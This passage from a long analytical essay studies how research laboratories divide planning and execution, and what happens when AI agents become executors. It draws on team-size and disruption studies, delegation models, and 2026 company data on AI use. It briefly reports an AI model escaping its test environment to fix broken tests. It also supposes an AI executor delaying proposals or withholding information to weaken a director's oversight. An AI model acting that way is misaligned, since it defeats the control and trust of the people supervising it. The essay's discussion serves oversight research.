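The pattern was different for breakthroughs, which Conti and Liu defined as papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Technicians had no observable effect on total output but were important for breakthroughs. Graduate students and postdocs with their own fellowships contributed about equally to breakthroughs, while postdocs without fellowships had no observable effect. Independence might explain part of the difference between the two groups of postdocs, since a postdoc with a fellowship can refuse the PI's project, as one of Jim's could. But fellowship committees also pick people who already look promising, and a laboratory that can afford more technicians can probably afford more ambitious experiments. The MIT department they studied is also unusually strong.

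### Who plans the work

In *Adaptating Organization in Science*, Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013) surveyed Japanese biology professors directly about decisions in their laboratories. They received replies from 396 laboratory heads and analysed the 309 laboratories that had at least one junior researcher and one PhD student. These laboratories had 3 to 45 members, with an average of nine. The heads rated their own and their staff's involvement in each of six tasks as 0 for no role, 1 for a supporting role or 2 for a leading role. Three of the tasks concerned planning: choosing the subject, forming the hypothesis and designing the experiments.

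Heads usually led the planning, but in 32 percent of laboratories other members helped lead it. In about half, the head also helped lead the experiments or data analysis. Only 20 percent had the textbook division of labor, in which the head leads the planning and writing and leaves the experiments to others.

Laboratory size made little difference to any of this. Its correlation with members' part in planning was 0.13, so size accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. In laboratories of up to a few dozen people, heads of large groups kept the planning to themselves almost as often as heads of small ones. This is the most direct evidence for the third premise. However, the heads filled in the questionnaire themselves, and they may overrate their own role or not know what their postdocs decide. A three-point scale also would not show whether a head who formally chooses the subject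 in practice approves whatever the staff suggest.

Sharing the planning seemed to help most in basic research, which aims to understand something rather than solve a practical problem. Basic laboratories whose members had a leading rather than supporting role in planning had about 50 percent more citations per staff member. In applied laboratories, the gain in citations was less certain, and there was no gain in the number of papers. When the head worked at the bench, basic laboratories had nearly 60 percent more citations per staff member, but applied ones had about a third fewer. In the published version, *Organizational design of University laboratories* (2015), Shibayama and colleagues concluded that overlapping roles suit basic research and strict separation suits applied research.

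The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether letting people plan led to the benefit. Heads may let people plan because those people are already good at it. The benefit was also clear only at higher-ranked universities.

Larger groups become more formal. Walsh and Lee (2015), in *The bureaucratization of science*, surveyed research projects and found that larger ones tended to be more bureaucratic, though each extra person made less difference than the one before. In a later presentation, *Rethinking Science as a Vocation*, Lee and Walsh list division of labour, standard procedures, hierarchy and decentralisation as features that come with size. Large companies combine hierarchy with decentralisation because senior managers set policy while middle managers make decisions that the owner of a small company would make herself. Similarly, a PI with fifty people may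 still choose the research programme but leave much of the choice of experiments to others. Walsh and Lee also found that the effect of size on some parts of this structure depended on how much people in a field rely on one another's work.

### Flat and tall teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, measured how widely a team shares its leading roles. Their lead ratio is

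L = (authors with a leading role) / (all authors)

An author has a leading role if the paper's contribution statement credits them with conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting or writing. Suppose the kidney paper had five authors. If the PI conceived the study, a postdoc wrote the paper, and the other three collected and analysed data, then L, the share of authors with a leading role, would be 2/5, or 0.4. L ranges from 1/n, when only one of n authors leads, to 1, when they all do. Xu and colleagues call teams with a low ratio "tall" and teams with a high ratio "flat".

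They used statements from 89,575 papers in four journals, where L, the share of a paper's authors who lead, averaged about 0.4. They then trained a neural network to infer roles from authors' careers and publications, and used it to estimate L for 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. The estimates correlated at 0.66 with the values from real statements. The share of teams in which a minority of the authors led (L below 0.5) rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015.

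Hierarchy seems to make a team's work less original. Flat teams were more likely to link topics that rarely appear together, and their papers had more influence after twenty years. Tall teams received more citations early on. Their leaders published more, while the people below them published less. The differences remained when Xu and colleagues compared the same researchers on different teams and controlled for team size, field and funding. They still describe the causes as unclear, because a PI might choose a flat team for an open question and a tall one for a well-defined job.

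The ratio is also a rough measure of research agency. It counts a student who wrote part of the paper as a leader even if the PI chose every question, and it again omits staff who are not authors. *Not Just Large* (2026) uses the same ratio and finds that tall teams dominate scientific production in East Asia, so the Japanese professors may keep more of the planning than professors elsewhere.

### The dispute over size and disruption

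Size might reduce originality even in a team that shares its leading roles. The best-known evidence comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2019. They used a disruption index based on how later papers cite a paper and its references. If later authors cite the paper but ignore the work it built on, the paper seems to have replaced that work. If they cite both, it seems to have developed that work further. For any paper,

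D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for purely developing work, to +1, for purely disruptive work. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, then D is 40/200, or 0.2.

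Wu and colleagues calculated the index for more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in the 2017 version of their study, and for 65 million in the published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. In the 2017 version, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. People working alone were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 percent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Small teams may choose different subjects, but nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for topic. However, small teams with grants from major government funders were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need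 to keep to a funded proposal, might explain this.

Critics argue that the index partly measures the length of the reference list. Suppose the paper in the example had listed more references. Ten of the 60 later papers that counted toward F might cite one of the added references and move to B. Another 200 papers might cite the added references but not the paper, and would join R. The index would fall from 0.2 to 20/400, or 0.05, although the discovery was the same. Larger teams tend to cite more references, and lists have grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average in *Nature* rose from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020. Using 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that the effect of team size was no larger than noise, and that disruption increased with team size once they controlled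 for factors such as the length of the reference list.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted only five years of citations, although small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention. Lin and colleagues reproduced the positive link between team size and disruption with a five-year window, but it turned negative when they counted citations over ten years or more. It also reversed when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over five years and then over twenty.

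In October 2026, Huang and Xie tried a different correction in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size over every period they tried, from two years to thirty. They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score was 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranked a random Nobel-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the old index.

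Lin and two colleagues answered the same month. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, pointed out that the new index treats obscure and famous references alike. Suppose N later papers cite a paper, a of them also cite one particular reference, and b other papers cite only that reference. The score against that reference is

d = (N − 2a) / (N + b)

It can be negative only if a is more than half of N, so a reference with fewer than N/2 citations in total can never make the paper look like a development of earlier work. Most reference lists contain many such references. For example, a 1995 paper that helped win a Nobel Prize reported producing an exotic state of matter in sodium, soon after another group had produced it in rubidium. The old index scores the paper at −0.55, as a development of earlier work, while the new one scores it at +0.61. When Lin and colleagues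 compared papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams still produced more of the papers that most strongly developed earlier work.

Neither side has settled the matter. Prizes reward importance, and important work often develops an earlier discovery, so the fact that an index ranks prizewinners highly is weak evidence that it measures disruption. Deleting references also raises a paper's score automatically, and Huang and Xie deleted more of them from larger teams' papers, which may have exaggerated the reversal. Lin and colleagues' comparison of papers with reference lists of equal length concerns those that most develop earlier work, and it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers. The finding about flat teams and unusual combinations of topics is safer evidence of a loss of novelty, because it doesn't use the disruption index. It also concerns who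 leads, which is closer to the third premise than the number of authors is.

### The Human Genome Project and CERN

The Human Genome Project and the experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each involved thousands of people but organised authority very differently.

The genome project began in 1990 with the simple goal of reading the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Public agencies in the United States, and later the Wellcome Trust in Britain, paid for most of the work and set its targets. Twenty centres in six countries contributed to the draft that appeared in 2001, and five of them did most of the sequencing. The project's standard for finished sequence allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters, and a centre could test a stretch by sequencing it again. After the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would finish first, the project's leaders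 moved up the date for a rough draft and concentrated the work in the largest centres. A small group, including funders and the heads of the centres, could still change the whole project's course, but no single scientist was in charge.

In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared CERN's experiments with molecular biology laboratories. Each biology laboratory had one dominant leader, but at CERN she found authority spread through the group. Most of the physicists worked for their home universities, so the spokesperson of an experiment could not simply hire, fire or command them. They settled technical choices through working groups and long rounds of meetings, and listed each paper's authors alphabetically. ATLAS, one of the two CERN experiments that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, has about three thousand authors.

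Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002), in *The organization of scientific collaborations*, offer a likely reason for the difference. They studied 53 collaborations between institutions in physics and related sciences and found that leadership was less centralised where people depended more on one another to collect and analyse data and report results. A centre could sequence part of chromosome 7 without waiting for those working on chromosome 22, whereas an error in one part of a CERN detector can affect everyone else's results. Chompalov and colleagues also found particle physics unusually participatory and warned against generalising from it, so CERN is not good evidence that every large project has to spread its authority.

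The genome project was much closer to the model of a few directors with many executors. It resembled de Prony's workshop, because nearly every position in a piece of DNA has one correct letter and someone else can check it. But it was unusual research, because its leaders knew at the start what the finished product would look like. Petersen and colleagues quote an earlier comparison in which the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a disruption score of 0.96, in the top 1 percent, while the 2001 genome paper scores −0.017, in the bottom 6 percent. They object that the first paper cites 6 earlier works and the second cites 452. The low score also doesn't reflect much of the genome's value, which lay in the research that others could do with it.

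Directors can therefore keep setting goals centrally at a very large scale when they can specify the product in advance, divide it into parts that people can complete separately, and test each part when it arrives. Sequencing and some applied research meet these conditions. Exploratory work is harder to run this way because its results keep raising new questions. The Japanese survey suggests that heads of laboratories with a few dozen people can do most of the planning themselves, but that basic research does better when they share it. None of these studies followed laboratories as they grew and recorded who made each decision, so it is unclear at what size a PI's control becomes nominal.

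The kidney laboratory faced its difficult decision in the fourteenth month, when the technician reported the low blood pressure. A PI with forty such projects would face a decision like that about every eleven days, and she would need to understand each project well enough to choose.

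## Why do directors hand over decisions as their executors multiply?

A PI with forty projects has to choose which decisions to make herself. Company managers face the same problem. Economists call the number of people one manager can supervise the span of control, and for human managers it is usually small. According to Fortune (2026), when a boss goes from six direct reports to twelve, coaching and mentoring suffer first. A director of AI executors might have hundreds of them to supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and says the right span depends on the goal, the field and how much reliability matters compared with cost. A simple model can still show which quantities set the limit.

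### How many executors one director can supervise

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why organisations tend to put specialists above generalists. Matching each problem with someone who can solve it is costly, so production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest up to people who specialise in hard ones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a simplified version of this model and quotes Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

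Suppose each executor takes a week over each task. He can settle a share z of his tasks alone and passes the others to the director. Each request for help costs her a share h of her working week. With n executors she gets n(1 − z) requests a week, which take up hn(1 − z) of her time. Her week is full when that equals 1, so her span is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

The numbers in the formulas below are illustrative. If a request takes a tenth of her week (h = 0.1) and executors settle 90 percent of their tasks on their own (z = 0.9), she can direct 100 executors. If they settle 99 percent, she can direct 1,000. Either way, she spends the whole week answering requests and never looks at the tasks her executors settled.

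A careful PI would want to look at some of them. Suppose she audits a share a of all tasks, chosen at random, and each audit takes a share c of her week. Then

n = 1 / (h(1 − z) + ac)

If she audits 10 percent of tasks (a = 0.1) at two hours each out of a forty-hour week (c = 0.05), and executors still settle 99 percent, the number of executors she can direct falls from 1,000 to about 167. Audits now take five-sixths of her time. Better executors would hardly help, because she could direct only 200 even if they never asked her anything. Cutting audits to 2 percent would let her direct 500. Once executors are good, the time she spends checking their work limits how many she can direct, so the easiest way for her to run a larger laboratory is to check less.

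Faster executors make this worse. An AI that finishes a week's task in half a day gets through ten tasks a week, so 17 such executors would produce about as much for her to check as 167 slower ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by producing more experiments, code and decisions every week than people can review. They could also narrow it, because AI systems leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and other AI systems can do some of the auditing, which would lower c. Automation also frees researchers' time for oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that companies may use that time to make AI more capable instead.

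The formula also assumes that executors know when to ask. It counts a task as settled whenever the executor doesn't pass it on, including when he has made a mistake without noticing. The kidney technician's task would have counted as settled even if he had told nobody about the low blood pressure. If 2 percent of the results that 167 executors report as settled are wrong, there are about three wrong results a week. Auditing 10 percent of tasks would catch one roughly every three weeks.

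*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agentic AI, describes agents that stop to ask people for missing information, for approval of irreversible actions or for judgements the system cannot make. But it found no general protocol for such requests, and it warned that human involvement has its own failure modes. Constant requests for confirmation can also wipe out the benefit of delegating. If executors refer every task to the director, z in the formula is 0, and with h at 0.1 she could direct only ten of them, even without audits.

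### Why directors approve what they have not checked

A director may sign a proposal without knowing enough to judge it, but the span formula still treats the decision as hers because it reached her desk. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but usually little control over what it does.

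In their model, a director and an executor choose among several projects. At the start neither knows what any project is worth, and some are so bad that an uninformed person would rather do none than pick one at random. The director has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the executor has probability e. The best project for the director is worth B to her. An informed executor recommends the project he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures congruence, the extent to which the executor's favourite project is also good for the director. If α is 1, his favourite is always as good for her as her own.

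When the director is informed, she picks her own favourite. When only the executor is informed, she approves his recommendation, since αB is better than nothing. The executor therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, and the director expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB

before subtracting the cost of the time she spends finding out.

If a director has so many projects that she is informed about one decision in twenty (E = 0.05), while her executors are informed about nine in ten (e = 0.9), she makes 5 percent of the decisions and they effectively make 85.5 percent. In the remaining 9.5 percent, nobody knows enough and nothing happens. If α is 0.8, she can expect about 0.73B, compared with 0.05B if she refused to approve anything she had not understood. Signing what she has not checked is therefore sensible. A rule requiring her signature on every project would change very little, because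 it would give her no more time to become informed.

A director also has less reason to look into decisions herself as her executors improve. In the model, the value to her of being informed is (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, this is 0.6B when executors are informed half the time and 0.28B when they are informed nine times in ten. With nearly perfect executors (α = 0.95 and e = 0.99), it drops to about 0.06B. But while α is given in the model, a real PI has to estimate it, mainly by looking. If an executor's aims drift away from hers after she has stopped looking, she may go on approving its proposals at the old rate.

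Aghion and Tirole extended the model to a director whose attention is divided among many subordinates. As their number grows, E falls for each of them and their real authority grows. Aghion and Tirole also found that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, with more subordinates than their attention alone would justify. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to study the options, and an overloaded manager can't overrule them very often. A manager with fewer subordinates could promise to pay less attention to their work, but they wouldn't believe the promise.

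This benefit probably does not fully carry over to AI. An AI executor might investigate just as thoroughly whether or not anyone is likely to overrule it. If so, an overloaded laboratory director would lose control, as in a human firm, without getting extra effort in return.

Urgency has much the same effect as overload. Suppose the director can start investigating only when a proposal arrives, and the project loses value every week she delays. The sooner the project will become obsolete, the sooner she should stop investigating and approve it, and if α is high enough she should approve it at once. An executor whose favourite project is bad for the director might therefore hold back the proposal until she has little time to study it, although Aghion and Tirole point out that a late proposal could make her suspicious.

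An executor may also have information that would make the director's own investigation easier. In the model, he gains from sharing it only if β, the value to him of her favourite project as a share of the value of his own favourite, is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. If he is informed nine times in ten, her favourite must be worth more than 90 percent as much to him as his own before he will share what he knows. An AI executor would have this reason to withhold information only if it preferred some projects to others. Bengio and colleagues designed their Predictor to have no such preferences, so if the design works, it has no reason to withhold information.

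Organisations can raise congruence by choosing and training people carefully and by restricting what they may do. Training and access permissions could do the same for AI. But it would be hard to tell from a laboratory's records who really decides. Counting how often the director overrules her executors is not enough, because executors learn not to propose what she would reject. A PI who never overrules anyone may have handed over control, or she may have taught everyone what she wants, as Jim did with his questions about dyes.

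### Advice, vetoes and delegation

The PI could ask the executor for the facts and decide herself, instead of approving or rejecting proposals. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) showed that the PI would often do better to let the executor decide.

In a standard example from this literature, the PI has to set the dose of a blood-pressure drug somewhere between 0 and 1, and as far as she knows any dose is equally likely to be right. The executor knows the ideal dose but prefers one that is 0.1 higher. If she lets him choose, the dose is always 0.1 too high. Her loss, measured as the squared error so that large mistakes count for more, is 0.01.

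If she asks him for the ideal dose, he has a reason to exaggerate. She knows this and discounts his answer, so he has a reason to exaggerate further. In the most informative outcome, he can credibly tell her only whether the ideal dose is above or below 0.3. She then picks the middle of the range, which is 0.65 or 0.15, and her average loss is about 0.031. That is about three times her loss if she lets him decide, although they disagree by only a tenth of the scale. If he preferred a dose 0.3 too high, her loss from letting him decide would be 0.09, and she would do slightly better to ignore him and choose 0.5, for an average loss of 0.083.

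Dessein's general result is that a director should delegate to a better-informed executor, rather than ask for advice, as long as their disagreement is not too large compared with her uncertainty. The awkward implication for laboratories is that as AI moves into work a PI understands less well, her uncertainty grows, so she should tolerate more disagreement before she takes a decision back.

Many plans for tool AI let the executor propose and give a person a veto. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the director worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto that stops the executor from going ahead with poor projects is better than full delegation at any feasible level of disagreement, provided such projects are common enough.

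Both results concern the director's average payoff, which is the wrong measure for some research. If one proposal in ten thousand could release a dangerous virus, a laboratory may accept slightly worse results on the others for a chance to stop that one. But the veto is valuable only if the director can recognise the dangerous proposal.

A director's right to decide may also make no difference to the outcome. Deimen and Szalay modelled a company in which one division gathers information and reports to another. The first division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the second accepts the advice, so the result is the same as if the first had made the decision. A PI who reads only an AI's summary of an experiment is in much the same position as the second division, even when the summary is honest.

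### When people are the slowest step

A director may also hand over decisions because waiting for her takes too long. The usual way to estimate this cost is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Suppose people keep a share s of the work on a project, measured by the time it took before AI, and AI does the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

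1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If people keep 5 percent of the work (s = 0.05) and AI does the rest 100 times faster (k = 100), the project goes about 17 times faster. No improvement in the AI can make the project more than 20 times faster, because the human part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| Speed of AI on its share of the work | People keep 5% | People keep 1% | People keep nothing |
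|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 times faster | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times faster | 20 | 91 | 1,000 |

When AI only doubles the speed of the work, removing people from the last 5 percent makes a laboratory's project just 5 percent faster. When AI is 100 times faster, removing them makes the project about six times faster again. In general, if people do a share s of the work and AI works k times faster than they do, handing their share to AI multiplies the project's speed by 1 + s(k − 1). The kidney group's Monday meeting caused little delay when experiments took months, but it could become the group's largest source of delay even if the meeting itself doesn't change.

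The formula assumes that people and AI take turns, but the PI's executors can work on other projects while she thinks about the blood-pressure result. The delay then holds up one project, not the whole laboratory. With enough projects running in parallel, the limit is again her span of control. In a race to publish one particular result, however, progress on other projects doesn't make up for the delay.

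Speed also does little good if the project is a mistake. Suppose people keep 1 percent of the work, all of it spent choosing directions, and their choices prevent every wasted project. If AI is ten times faster than people, a rival laboratory that uses only AI could waste about 8 percent of its projects before it lost its lead. If AI is 100 times faster, the rival would work twice as fast as the laboratory with people and could waste half its projects. This comparison counts only the time lost to bad projects, but it shows that as AI gets faster, human judgement has to prevent more errors to justify the same delay.

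In 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated how much the work still done by humans limits AI research. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what this implied about their total research output, assuming that coding had once taken half their time and that AI had not sped up the other half.

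If the other work were a strict bottleneck, every project would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers who no longer had to spend any time coding could then do at most twice as much of the other work, and would have a use for at most twice as much code. Eight times as much code would be pointless. Kwa therefore inferred that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else, for instance if researchers run ten rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A common economic formula for this case is

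research output = √(C × N)

where C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. After allowing for some low-value code, Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought a figure above 2 was likely.

Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa relied too heavily on a single measure. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the new code has very little value, useful code has risen only about 2.5 times. Kwa's formula would then show research output rising by a factor of about 1.6. One developer who uses coding agents reported that good product ideas had become the main bottleneck, because his team could test ideas more easily but found good ones about as often as before.

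In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because overall progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity. By one estimate of how much each matters, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

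The dispute affects how much pressure a PI is under to automate her own judgement. If abundant execution can substitute for some of that judgement, a laboratory can gain a lot from AI while people still choose the questions. Otherwise, judgement is the only thing left to speed up, and a laboratory that automates it successfully will outpace the others.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

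Gwern Branwen applied Amdahl's law more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If half the time a trading program takes to act is spent waiting for a person to approve the trade, better software can at most double its speed. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Branwen also thinks people rarely want just advice, since a driver using Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, would rather arrive without having to drive.

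The essay also argues that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions. It can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known that such choices help. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Similarly, an AI that could choose the next group of mice after each result might explain the kidney scarring with fewer animals than one that could only analyse a finished data set.

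*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that companies are building agents because customers want them. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its designers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That is a worrying way to complete a task, but the model was still doing the task it had been given, so the example is better evidence that capable systems choose steps nobody expected than that they come to choose their own goals.

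The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who defends tools, accepts that agents are useful and that companies will build them, and he does not insist on keeping people in every loop. He expects most of a system's intelligence to come from large models trained to predict fixed data. These models are not agents, but he expects agents to use them much as a worker uses a forklift. This answers the argument about intelligence better than the economic one, because a company with such a model still has to decide whether a person or an agent will use it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that tool AIs may well be important parts of a safe agent, but argues that anyone who can build a safe agent from them can probably build an unsafe one by the same methods.

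Another reply came from someone who works in high-frequency trading, the industry in Branwen's example. He wrote that its programs are among the most autonomous AI systems in use, but that their owners tightly restrict what they can do. He also thought there were many possibilities between a system that only gives advice and one that pursues a goal by any means available. An AI that selects its own training examples has more freedom than Google Maps but is far from fully autonomous.

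*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an arrangement in that middle ground. An operator let AI agents write the software and do much of the technical review, and she did not inspect their work line by line. She decided which changes went into the live product and which lessons the agents could carry into later work, and she gave them no access to the product's data. In the formulas, this makes both a and s small while leaving a person in charge wherever a mistake would last. She still had to understand what each automated review had examined and what its result could prove. This was a single software project, and software changes can be held for approval before they go live. Laboratories have fewer clear points for such approval, although ordering a dangerous reagent or submitting a paper would qualify.

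These replies work best for the steps of a project. Branwen's examples are mostly of people who approve individual moves, trades or routes, where the human share of the work is large and each decision is small. A PI chooses a research question less often. If that choice is 1 percent of the work and AI is ten times faster than people, handing it over saves only about 8 percent of the total time, and a PI might reasonably forgo that saving to keep the choice. Drexler's view that strategy seldom needs machine speed holds under those conditions. If AI is 1,000 times faster than people, however, that 1 percent would take more than 90 percent of the project's time.

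Ide and Talamàs modeled how restricting AI to advice would affect a whole economy's output. In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve, and firms hire some as workers and others as "solvers" who help when workers get stuck. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI, much like Karnofsky's tool, can only help people who get stuck. Total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because the restriction leaves computing power idle.

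The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only advise, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable do best when AI is autonomous, because it gives them a supply of cheap workers. So in a laboratory, the PIs, who have the authority to restrict AI to giving advice, would lose the most by doing so, while the technicians who would gain usually have no say.

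But an autonomous AI in Ide and Talamàs's model need not have any research agency. They state that the model does not specify where opportunities for production come from, and that workers, human or AI, only pursue them. A PI who chose the protein and then handed the whole kidney study to an AI would be using autonomous AI in their sense. Their result gives her a strong reason to hand over the experiments and routine problem-solving, but no reason to hand over the choice of question. It also assumes that a solver knows at least as much as the workers she helps, so it does not apply to a PI whose executors know more than she does.

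## Who sets the goals when AI does research work now?

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how their own researchers and customers divide work with AI. These figures are the best available test of the fourth premise, that AI can fill the executor's place. To do so, AI has to be able to do the work and has to stay within the request. For research that people do on computers, the evidence that AI can do the work is now strong, but it is more doubtful that AI stays within the request.

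Most of the figures come from companies that sell the systems, and the companies often used an AI model to read and classify the records. An important exception is an assessment by METR, the evaluation group where Kwa works, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

### Decisions in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers programming in general. The company's economists analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a session, the user types a request, Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands, and the user replies. A typical session has about four such rounds. Each request leads to around ten actions on average, and occasionally more than a hundred.

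The economists had an AI model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

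If the kidney PI asked Claude to compare scar scores in the two groups of mice and to treat each litter as one observation, she would be making two planning decisions. Claude would choose the programming language and write the code. She dealt with the company that made her mice in roughly the same way. But the average user also left Claude 30 percent of the planning. Planning includes deciding what to make and when it is finished, and a contractor with that share of the decisions would have a real say in the project.

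The 70 percent may also overstate how much users control. Suppose Claude suggests three ways to analyse the data and recommends the second, and the user types "yes". A classifier could reasonably credit that decision to the user, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms she may have had only formal authority. The study also left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which make up a substantial share of use and in which people presumably make fewer decisions.

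Users who know more about a task get Claude to do more per request. The classifier rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles a month-end case. A request typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

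Experts also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above succeeded in 28 to 33 percent. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

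This lends some support to the laboratory comparison, because it suggests that a director needs a working knowledge of the problem but can leave much of the technique to whoever carries out the work. The economists compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, so experts' choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly needs less correction from Claude and may look more expert for that reason.

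### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's figures are more relevant to the question because they come from its own research organisation. The company published them in September 2026 with its announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked.

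An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Four agents that each run for a little over six hours come to 3.1 agent-workdays, whether or not they solve the problem. The ratio therefore measures how much the researchers delegate, and is only weak evidence of how much more research they get done. Some delegate far more than others. The median researcher used over $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while those in the top tenth used over $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build its computing systems.

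OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

That last result is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A decision to abandon a project may take twenty tokens, while a program may take tens of thousands. The kidney PI's choice after the blood-pressure result would have fitted in a short email, although the technician's records for that week ran to many pages. Even if AI made every important decision in a laboratory, planning could still be a small share of its output. OpenAI's direct statement that people still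 set its research priorities is more informative.

People also step in during the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks that researchers had given to agents, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The excluded tasks probably include much of the work where a PI's judgement matters most, such as deciding whether an odd result is real.

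The clearest sign that AI has taken over a technical job comes from OpenAI's support staff. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI's researchers know of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Troubleshooting took up much of the time in the materials laboratories that Woo and Walsh studied, and the staff of shared facilities do a lot of it. OpenAI's researchers now take many of these problems to an agent first.

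### How much of the work Claude leads

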